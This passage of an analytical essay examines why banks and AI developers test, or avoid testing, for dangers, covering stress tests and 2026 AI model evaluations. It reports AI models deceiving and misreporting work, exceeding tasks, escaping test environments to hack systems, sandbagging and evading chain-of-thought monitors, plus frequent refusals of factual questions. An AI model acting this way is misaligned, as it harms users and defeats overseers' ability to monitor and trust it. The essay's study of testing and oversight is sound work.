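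New Century, once the second-largest lender to borrowers with poor credit, is harder to excuse. Its quality-assurance staff reported severe errors in the loans they audited. The chief operating officer recommended removing these results from the statistics that tracked loan performance. Saving money can't explain that recommendation, because the company had already paid for the audits. The company later dissolved the department. Its internal auditors then rated the loan production department "unsatisfactory" in seven of nine reviews. The head of the lending business cut the auditors' budget and complained that the group was "out of control".

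### Why the banks' own stress tests were mild

Banks also ran stress tests on themselves, working out how much they would lose if, say, house prices collapsed and unemployment doubled. In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009), Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, considered why these tests had given so little warning.

Some of his reasons involve honest error. The banks had fitted their models to a calm decade, so a crisis looked almost impossible, and no bank could easily work out how other banks' troubles would spread to it. But he also described a meeting before the crisis at which British officials asked bankers which shocks they tested for and learned that the shocks were very modest. Emirates 24/7 reprinted one banker's explanation, which left the other bankers staring at their shoes. Staff had "absolutely no incentive" to test for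 a severe shock and show the results to their managers, because in such a shock they would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank.

This is one remark at one meeting, retold years later by an official with an argument to make. Still, people inside firms rarely state the motive so plainly, and the reasoning makes sense. A severe test would have immediately lost the people who designed it goodwill, and its benefits would have come in a disaster whose costs they expected others to cover. As in the earlier liability example, they expected to bear too small a share of the harm for testing to be worthwhile.

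### Did the managers believe in what they were selling?

If bankers had known that the housing market was about to crash, the main problem would have been dishonesty, and more testing would not have helped much. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong investigated whether bankers knew by looking at what the bankers did with their own homes.

A manager might praise mortgage securities in public because the job required it, but the job gave the manager no reason to buy a holiday house. Someone who expected a crash could sell their home and rent for a few years. Because selling a family home is so disruptive, the researchers also looked for a milder sign of awareness, which was whether people avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one.

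"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" used public records to trace the property dealings of 400 mid-level managers on the attendance list of a 2006 securitisation conference. For comparison, it also traced the dealings of two well-paid groups without inside knowledge: 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

During the boom, the securitisation managers were more likely than the comparison groups to buy second homes or move to more expensive ones, especially in Southern California, where the bubble was larger. They also failed to sell in time. Their property did worse overall than that of the other two groups, and managers whose employers' shares fell furthest in the crisis did particularly badly. Rising bonuses may explain how they could afford the houses, but people who foresaw a crash would presumably have spent the money on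 something else.

The result counts strongly against the view that the typical manager knew what was coming. It is weaker evidence about whether managers knew the loans were bad. A manager could know that a quarter of the loans in a pool broke the lender's rules and still believe that rising house prices would let the borrowers refinance. The study also covered middle managers, and the executives who decided how many loans to sample may have known more or less than they did.

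House purchases also can't show whether a belief was an honest mistake or a convenient one. The managers earned their living from the idea that housing was safe, so Bénabou's model of collective denial would predict that their optimism was sincere. But stock analysts and lawyers also failed to foresee the crash, and they had much less reason to deceive themselves. Only the managers' extra buying needs a special explanation, and it could come from motivated belief or simply from years of working among people who were enthusiastic about housing.

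The case for testing holds even if bankers sincerely believed in the housing market. If Haldane's banker was right, the people who could have run a severe test had no reason to, and colleagues who never saw one had less reason to doubt the market when they looked for homes of their own.

### Taking the choice of test away from the banks

In the same week as Haldane's speech, the US Treasury announced that supervisors would themselves test the country's 19 largest banks. Each bank had to estimate its losses over two years under the same two economic scenarios, one expected and one worse. Supervisors compared the estimates with one another and with their own, and published each bank's results in May 2009. Under the worse scenario, the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion, and ten of them needed to raise a total of $75 billion in new capital.

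The 2009 stress test addressed several reasons banks had for not examining their own losses. The banks couldn't choose an easy scenario, and being tested didn't make a bank look suspect because all its large competitors were tested too. A bank that fell short could also survive the result, since it had six months to raise the money privately and the Treasury would supply whatever it couldn't raise. Only GMAC, a lender that had grown out of General Motors, needed public money to fill its gap.

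The 2009 stress test gave investors new information. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino found in *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014) that investors had largely guessed which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. Shares in banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls fell relative to the others. However, the test was not especially severe. Its worse scenario assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, and the actual average was 9.3%.

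European supervisors had a harder time, partly because they had no common fund to cover any capital shortfalls they found. In July 2010 Ireland's two largest banks passed the European test, and four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Dexia, a Belgian and French bank, passed comfortably in July 2011 and needed rescuing that October. A supervisor without the money to deal with a bad result may have its own reasons to choose a mild test, although these failures could also reflect poor forecasting.

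### Learning to pass

Banks can adapt to a stress test that is repeated. European banks estimate their own losses under the supervisors' scenario, which leaves them some choice of model. In *Modeling Your Stress Away* (2018), Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs compared the 2014 and 2016 tests. They estimated what each bank's projected losses in 2016 would have been under its 2014 model, allowing for changes in the riskiness of its loans. Model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks that the new scenario would have hit hardest. Honest improvements to the models should not systematically offset the new scenario, so this is fairly strong evidence that banks were managing their results.

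Other evidence is more favorable to the tests. *Backtesting European Stress Tests* (2017), by Thomas Philippon, Pierre Pessarossi and Boubacar Camara, used the banks' estimates to predict losses under the economic conditions that actually followed. The predictions were unbiased on average, though there were signs that banks in countries with weaker banking systems had understated their risks. A test can apparently remain informative even if some participants bias their answers.

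In the United States, the Federal Reserve runs its own stress test models, so banks can't adjust them, but they can learn what to expect. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found in 2015 that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated. This could simply mean that the banks' risks had hardly changed, but it suggests that the 2014 test added little new information and that a bank could plan around the next one.

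An older American stress test shows how inaccurate a model can become when it isn't updated. From 2002, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big government-backed mortgage companies, set part of their required capital using a stress test whose details were public. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen (2015) found that the regulator never updated the model's estimates of how often borrowers would default, even as lending changed, and that the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices. The government had to take over both companies in September 2008.

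The Federal Reserve long kept parts of its stress test models secret so that banks could not tailor their holdings to them. Banks objected that they could not plan for or challenge a capital requirement based on a hidden calculation. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models and invite comments on each year's scenarios in advance. This would make it easier to find errors and to prepare for the test.

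Stress tests that give every bank the same scenario can also miss the same risks at every bank. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew their money. It was not yet subject to the supervisory stress test, but the test probably would not have exposed the problem, because the main scenario in 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank's own models did show that it was breaching its limits on interest-rate risk, and its managers responded by changing the models' assumptions.

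## What does an AI developer gain or lose by finding a danger?

OpenAI twice got bad results from tests of its own models in 2026. The first time, it lost several weeks and restricted the product. The second time, it cancelled a release. Losses like these could discourage testing, but only if the developer could have avoided them by not testing. A developer may suffer a loss because it knows of a danger, because it has told others about it, or because of something it or its model did. Staying ignorant protects it from the first two kinds of loss but can make the third more likely.

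### What the Astra finding cost

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

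Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a longer list of losses. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were also waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety research first. The company described "great cost and delays" to its research.

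The new monitoring also took a lot of computing power. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. If staff can't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstated this as "a fifth of the machine", since unmonitored work needs no extra computing power.

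The test result caused only part of this. OpenAI later said the two-week pause followed its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July, which did not involve Astra. The monitoring rules also covered training and tests with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI extended them to every use of Astra with tools because of the Astra finding. So the pause was mainly a penalty for the break-in, while OpenAI halted the Astra work and added the extra monitoring because it knew what Astra might be able to do. The hold on the largest run seems to have had both causes.

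OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cyber functions. The delay was short, but some costs continue while OpenAI sells the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company uses tools for detecting misaligned behaviour to monitor customers' use of Astra, at "significant compute cost".

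### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had scrapped the release, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) quotes Jain as also criticizing how the model reported its work to users.

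OpenAI incurred this penalty because of what it knew about the model. It applied its own standard, and the public learned of the problem only after the company had decided to cancel the model. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help.

But the flaws would have undermined that selling point. A customer who leaves an agent alone for hours needs to know that it will stay within its task and report its actions honestly. If OpenAI had skipped the tests and released the model, some customers would probably have discovered the flaws, perhaps after losing data or money. Skipping the tests would have postponed part of the loss and moved some of it to customers. The release delay was also limited, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2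 Astra, in mid-November.

A developer can also keep using a model that it doesn't sell. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a debate inside both companies about reserving future frontier models for internal use. An unreleased version of Claude has already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. If a model can still speed up its developer's research, the developer loses only part of the model's value when a test result blocks its release, so it has less to fear from testing. But the developer is then using a model it considers too dangerous for others, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

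### How outsiders responded

Most experts who commented on the two decisions approved of them. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, found it odd that anyone would debate the GPT-6.1 decision, because nobody asks whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, called it great news that a company would stop a release, but wanted independent oversight of such decisions.

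Some people in computer security were more critical of the Astra announcement. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, quotes John Strand, the owner of a security company, who said that AI companies had warned others for over a year about the need for safeguards without adopting them themselves. Nick Mo, who runs another security company, argued that limiting legitimate customers hinders defenders while criminals use freely available models with similar abilities. OpenAI got some credit for disclosing the result, but it also faced more demands for regulation. Those demands may not hurt OpenAI, which has itself asked governments to act.

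Regulators' interest could be more expensive. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Such investigations would concern the companies' conduct, because the agents affected outsiders' computers, but disclosure still matters because it gave the Commission a detailed account of what happened.

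The companies also caused the harm while testing for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had reduced its model's safeguards so that testers could see everything it could do. If regulators penalise poor containment, developers will have a reason to test more securely. But if developers conclude that any demanding hacking test may bring an investigation, they could run easier tests instead. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers believe a research exemption puts such testing entirely outside the European law. That would remove this reason to run easier tests, but also a reason to test securely.

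In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they want to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. The suit targets the companies' conduct, but it uses these warnings as evidence, so any penalty would partly punish disclosure. This discourages executives from giving warnings more than it discourages testing, because they can warn about AI in general without testing a model, and can stop warning without testing any less. The suit would be a stronger reason to avoid tests if it relied on the results of specific evaluations.

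### Research as evidence at Meta

Meta is the nearest precedent for a technology company having its own research used against it. In 2021, when the company was still called Facebook, former employee Frances Haugen gave internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*. One slide about Instagram, which the company owns, read: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company replied that the newspaper had taken the research out of context. It said that on 11 of the 12 problems the research covered, teenage girls struggling with the problem more often said Instagram helped than made it worse.

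Congress held hearings, and in 2023 dozens of American states sued Meta, partly on the basis of its internal research. The states accused Meta of designing its products to keep young people using them while misleading the public about the harm. Although these claims concerned Meta's conduct, the research made them easier to argue because it suggested that the company had known about the harm. A competitor that had never surveyed teenagers would not have created evidence that could be leaked and used against it.

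In a filing that Reuters reported on in November 2025, American school districts alleged that Meta ended a 2020 study called Project Mercury and withheld the result because it was bad for the company. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta's spokesman said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. One weakness is that participants knew they had given up Facebook, so they may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

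If the plaintiffs are right, Meta concealed a result it had and avoided the results of any follow-up. But the decision came before Haugen's disclosures, so fear of another leak can't explain it. That explanation better fits allegations the *Washington Post* published in September 2025. Current and former employees said that after 2021 Meta's lawyers had screened, and sometimes blocked, research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on such subjects since the start of 2022. A reported settlement in 2026 does not show which account is right, since a company may settle even a weak case against it to avoid the expense and risk of a trial.

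AI developers differ in that they have promised to test for certain dangers and usually publish the results, so a missing report is easier to notice than a cancelled survey. But they also produce many internal findings that nobody outside the company expects to see, and after what happened to Meta, a lawyer might advise them not to write those down.

### What a developer gains by looking

The most direct benefit of finding a danger is the chance to fix it. When OpenAI tested Astra on recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, the model found and used two more flaws that were previously unknown. OpenAI began reporting them to the people who could repair them. Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol also showed OpenAI what it could improve. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with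 59% for Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

These are OpenAI's own measurements, and a better score doesn't guarantee a safer model. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix its cause. But a developer has to find a fault before it can correct it.

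Finding a danger early can also prevent an accident that would hurt the developer much more. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in July. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. That looks more like an honest error than avoidance, but it led to a two-week pause in training. After a more destructive escape, a developer could lose its customers or its freedom to operate. This gives developers a strong reason to look for dangers, although it weakens once the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay for.

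The value of trust is harder to estimate. Governments and large customers may prefer a supplier that admits to problems, particularly if they plan to let its agents work in their own systems. Astra's rating led OpenAI to withhold certain cyber functions from the public, but the company offered them to selected defenders, which made them a special product for trusted partners.

A dangerous result can also bring publicity, because a test showing that a model is dangerously good at hacking also shows how capable it is. When OpenAI explained the Critical rating, it reported that Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks and had needed far fewer tokens than Sol on a private one. Critics have long suspected developers of exaggerating danger to get publicity. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because of the risk of misuse,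 and some researchers accused it of seeking attention. It released the full version nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

Publicity is a poor explanation for the Astra finding as a whole. The company supported the finding with working attacks, and stopping work on a valuable model is an expensive way to get publicity. Developers are probably most tempted to exaggerate when a finding will make headlines but doesn't oblige them to act.

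Publicity also gives developers little reason to look for misalignment. A bank might pay more for a model that can hack well enough to test the bank's defences, but no customer wants one that misreports its own work. If commercial motives distort testing, developers would probably overstate some dangerous abilities and miss bad tendencies. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 doesn't fit that pattern, though it is only one case.

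### What rivals do to the price

A developer that stops to deal with a danger also falls behind those that continue. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need for a pause like OpenAI's, because its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Anthropic may have been right, but either way it could keep training while OpenAI had stopped some of its work.

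In the earlier example, a bad result cost the developer 40 in safeguards, and testing paid only if the developer expected to bear more than about 17% of the harm. Suppose that adding the safeguards also takes long enough for a rival to win customers worth another 20. A bad result then costs 60, and testing pays only if the developer expects to bear more than 23% of the harm. If every developer had to stop at the same point, the extra loss would disappear and the threshold would fall back to 17%.

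OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for collective action by the leading developers, together with government measures that "shift incentives". According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI believes its pause hurt it competitively and argues that a developer holding back alone can fall behind. OpenAI would benefit if its rivals had to slow down too, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

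OpenAI had already dealt with the problem differently in its 2025 Preparedness Framework. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to show that it is.

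*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes two critics who saw a race to the bottom: Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI. Their worry is reasonable, since the least careful developer could lead the rest to lower their standards step by step, even if each stayed slightly safer than the last. But the clause also means a developer has less to lose by discovering a danger. Without it, a developer might fear having to withhold a model while a rival sold an equally dangerous one. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced its safeguards for Astra.

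The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The company also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra, it stopped only the work that fell short of its new security controls. OpenAI could argue that these controls were the safeguards the framework required, so no longer halt was necessary. A stricter reader might say that the company made its rule less demanding just as it began to apply. In either case, the finding disrupted OpenAI's work less than someone reading the framework in 2025 would have expected.

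OpenAI had even less to lose from another finding about Astra, because no such rule applied. The *Safety overview* reports that reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, is a less reliable way to monitor Astra than Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging, it could do so undetected. The 2025 framework treats sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for research, without the High and Critical thresholds it sets for cyber ability. OpenAI published the results and released the model, noting that the results came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring. A developer can more easily disclose a finding that does not require a delay, but such a finding also does less to protect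 people.

### Two readings of Anthropic's change

Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards had not kept up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to unilateral pauses, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

This arguably weakens safety. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company that can decide case by case will be under the most pressure to continue. Goldman and Kahn quote Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had a similar concern about OpenAI's 2025 changes. She found it troubling that companies might give less priority to certain risks just as their models began to approach them. Employees at both companies who know about the unreleased models told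 Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

On the other reading, the change makes it easier to report results honestly. If a test result would automatically stop the company, everyone who designs, runs or interprets the test has a reason to hope that the result stays below the threshold. Removing the automatic consequence lets them report a danger without shutting down their colleagues' work.

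The same example can show when each reading is right. Suppose cheaper safeguards are also available, which cost 10 instead of 40 and remove three-quarters of the harm. One developer has promised to use the full safeguards whenever a test reveals a danger. Another is free to choose and picks whichever option costs it least. The table gives the average value to society, counting all the harm.

| Share of the harm the developer expects to pay for | Bound to full safeguards | Free to choose |
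|---|---|---|
| 5% | Doesn't test: 40 | Doesn't test: 40 |
| 10% | Doesn't test: 40 | Tests, uses cheaper safeguards: 81 |
| 25% | Tests, uses full safeguards: 90 | Tests, uses cheaper safeguards: 81 |
| 50% | Tests, uses full safeguards: 90 | Tests, uses full safeguards: 90 |

Dropping the promise helps a great deal if the promise kept the developer from testing, and does moderate damage if the developer would have tested anyway. If these are the only two possibilities, then with these numbers the promise is better for society only if there is more than an 82% chance that the developer will test honestly despite it. Dropping the promise makes no difference to a developer that bears almost none of the harm, because that developer has no use for the result under either policy.

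The example leaves out some important points in the promise's favour. Anthropic was already running many dangerous capability evaluations before February, so the promise had not stopped it from testing, although it could have affected how hard the company looked or how it interpreted the results. A public promise may also encourage rivals to make one, and employees can appeal to it when managers are in a hurry. However, a company can rewrite a promise when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did, so it was never as binding as the table implies.

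Anthropic's conduct since the change fits either reading. In September, it raised its estimate of alignment risk. A company that had to stop at some higher level of risk might have hesitated to do that, but Anthropic might have published the same estimate under the old policy. Its spokesperson told Mills in November that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security. Under the old policy, outsiders could compare such decisions with a commitment to pause, but they now depend much more on Anthropic's explanation of why it stopped or went ahead.

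## Do AI developers avoid finding out?

AI developers have reasons both to avoid bad results and to look for them, so their incentives alone don't show what they do. Gaps in their testing are also hard to interpret. A developer may skip a test to avoid a bad result, but also because the test costs too much, the launch is close, or nobody yet knows how to run the test well. Three questions help to separate avoidance from these other explanations.

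| Question | Answer if the problem is cost, haste or immature methods | Answer if the developer is avoiding the result |
|---|---|---|
| Would the developer accept the test if someone else ran it for free? | Yes, given enough time | No, or only on terms that weaken it |
| Where are the gaps largest? | Where tests are expensive, slow or unreliable | Where a bad result would cost the developer most |
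| What happens to effort as a model nears a threshold? | It rises, because the result matters more | It falls, or the test becomes easier to pass |

No single answer is conclusive. For example, finding that a model could help someone make biological weapons would be expensive for its developer, but biological tests are also among the hardest to run, so missing tests could reflect either avoidance or difficulty. Most of the evidence also comes from what developers publish, which leaves out any tests they keep private.

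### Do developers accept tests run by others?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own misalignment tests on the other's models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic's testers found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI's testers found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, on some tests up to 70% of the time. A rival has a strong incentive to find faults, so a developer that wanted to avoid bad news would have been unlikely to agree to this. But the models were already on sale, so no result could delay their launch, and the tests did not cover the biological and cyber abilities for which the companies had set thresholds.

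Outside testers work under tighter limits before a launch. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some were getting far less time with unreleased models, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit, so they couldn't run large tests before release.

Haste is enough to explain the short testing periods. The usage limits are harder to explain by cost, since a company with many millions of users could presumably spare more capacity for a few testers. Still, an unreleased model may run on only a few machines, and a developer may restrict access to it for security. The testers who complained to Axios also have an interest in getting more access, and the article doesn't name the developers they meant.

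Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." A tester who wants to be invited back might leave the most awkward experiment out of the proposal. The developer would then avoid that test without having to refuse it, and nobody outside would know it had been left out.

Testers may also receive a version of the model whose safeguards hide what it can do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that government institutes and other outside evaluators mainly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because they could not get other versions. Such a test shows how well the safeguards work, but a refusal can conceal a dangerous ability. Giving testers a model without safeguards costs little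 money, but it could do serious damage if someone stole or misused it.

In September 2026 OpenAI asked the US Congress for common testing rules and independent assessment. A company that wanted to avoid finding out probably wouldn't ask for this, although a rule that binds every developer would also remove the competitive disadvantage of testing carefully. The leading developers generally accept outside tests, but they decide how much time and access testers get, and often which version of the model they test. There is no public case of a leading developer refusing a free and workable test because it feared the result.

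### Are the gaps largest where bad news would cost most?

A developer can test a model with or without its safeguards. Testing without them is more likely to produce bad news, because it shows what a criminal could do after stealing the model or bypassing its safeguards. A developer that wanted to avoid bad news would therefore skip that test. Bowen and colleagues reviewed what six companies had published about their models, mostly in 2024.

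| Developer and model | Tests without safeguards | Tests with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version passed set thresholds | None |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | Results, but no refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on weapons, which doesn't identify the version | The same sentence |
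| Alibaba, Qwen2 | None | A brief check of answers about crime, fraud and similar subjects |
| DeepSeek, V3 | None | None |

Google's reporting fits the avoidance pattern, but Anthropic did the opposite, publishing the results more likely to look bad and leaving out the reassuring ones. Meta's case is more troubling than Google's because anyone could download Llama 3.1 and remove its safeguards, so the results without safeguards were the ones that mattered. Meta did run hacking tests on models it described as having no guardrails, but Bowen and colleagues point out that these models still refused some requests. Google's customers could also remove Gemini 1.5's safeguards, by retraining it on data of their choice.

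These are gaps in what the two companies have published, and either may have run better tests in private. A developer that trains a model to be useful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time also faces a modest practical obstacle, because it never has a version without safeguards and must make one specially for the test.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked for a similar pattern in reporting on bias, privacy, environmental damage and other social effects. They scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to make sense of the results). Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while outsiders' averaged 2.64. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for each subject. A search for studies of bias would have missed any that ignored it, whereas a developer's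 report that ignored bias scored 0.

Developers used to report their energy use and emissions but did so much less after the third quarter of 2023, so immature measurement methods can't explain the change. An employee at one developer told the researchers that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything." Another said that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required.

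Those are unusually frank statements of motive, but a company that pays for its own electricity already knows roughly how much it uses, so when it doesn't report emissions it is withholding information rather than avoiding it. For privacy and the treatment of data workers, Reuel and colleagues mostly blame a lack of good methods, and some interviewees mentioned staff shortages.

Developers reported on offensive output more consistently than on any other subject, although a bad result there is embarrassing too. One interviewee said companies concentrate on it because they worry about their reputations. Customers will soon notice if a chatbot is abusive, so the developer gains little by not knowing. Few customers would notice a chatbot's carbon emissions or its ability to help with a rare pathogen. Developers may therefore avoid bad news mainly when they expect nobody else to find it.

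The study did not test this idea on dangerous capabilities. It left out joint work with outside testers on subjects such as biological weapons, and its ten interviews are too few to show how common any motive is.

### Does effort fall as a model nears a threshold?

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined the reports that leading developers had published with their models by mid-2025. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices. His main complaint was that developers published worrying scores and then declared the models safe without explaining why.

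OpenAI, for example, gave its o3 model four biology tests. It wrote that o3 came close to the highest score on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed o3 below its High threshold and did not explain which result would have led it to decide otherwise. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them with human scores. Cost is a poor excuse for these omissions, since the companies had already paid for the tests and only had to write down how they interpreted the results.

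He also gave examples of weak elicitation. Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind at first gave a model one attempt at each AI research task and reported a score of about 0.15. It then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. This example also counts in Google DeepMind's favour, because the company published the higher, more worrying score itself.

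Two of his examples suggest that it became easier for a model to stay below a test's danger threshold as models improved. Anthropic had once planned to give a model ten tries at each AI research task and count a single success as a pass, but it later allowed only one try. A model that succeeds on 10% of its tries has a 65% chance of passing if it gets ten. And when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said one biology test could no longer rule out danger because the model scored too well. For the Claude 4 models, it simply reported that their scores on this test were below the threshold.

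These examples are suggestive but not typical. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he had picked them because outsiders lack the information for a systematic comparison. Anthropic also concluded at the time that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous and gave it stronger safeguards, which a company dodging its own thresholds would not have done. One reader replied that high thresholds are reasonable because the tests don't require long memory or continuous learning, which matter in real work. That could justify a high threshold, but it doesn't justify failing to explain it.

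OpenAI has sometimes put more effort into testing when the stakes rose. In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and alter, it trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity to estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. The trained copies were still weaker than o3, which OpenAI rated below High, and OpenAI released the model. Although the result suited the company, the method was demanding. OpenAI also had a strong reason to find out, because it couldn't recall the model once people had downloaded it, and outsiders could have done the same training and published what they found.

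OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra is also evidence against a decline in effort. The company built new tests for Critical biological capability. It also published a correction that accounted for refusals and raised one score above the danger threshold.

A reorganisation at OpenAI points the other way. According to an AI-generated summary, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), the company dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave the team's work on catastrophic risks to other groups. The timing is awkward because OpenAI slowed Astra that same month. But testing evidently continued, since the company confirmed the Critical rating soon afterwards. OpenAI's assessments of later models should make it clearer whether the new arrangement leads to weaker tests.

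### Developers that publish little

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven experts graded the companies, although not every expert graded every subject. The grades for risk assessment cover dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation and outside testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Three Chinese companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and the French company Mistral each received an F.

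In the index, the companies that have publicly promised to act on bad test results also publish the most tests. None of the four companies with an F has published a full safety framework, so a bad result would not trigger any public commitment. This pattern suggests that developers don't skip tests mainly for fear of crossing their own thresholds, because then those with the strictest frameworks should test least.

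One possible explanation is that companies that take the dangers seriously both write a framework and run the tests, while a company that wanted to avoid bad news altogether might do neither. Smaller budgets could also explain part of the pattern, or managers may believe the dangers are remote. According to the index, Mistral's leaders consistently play down extreme risks. If they sincerely believe the risks are small, they would see little point in paying for the tests.

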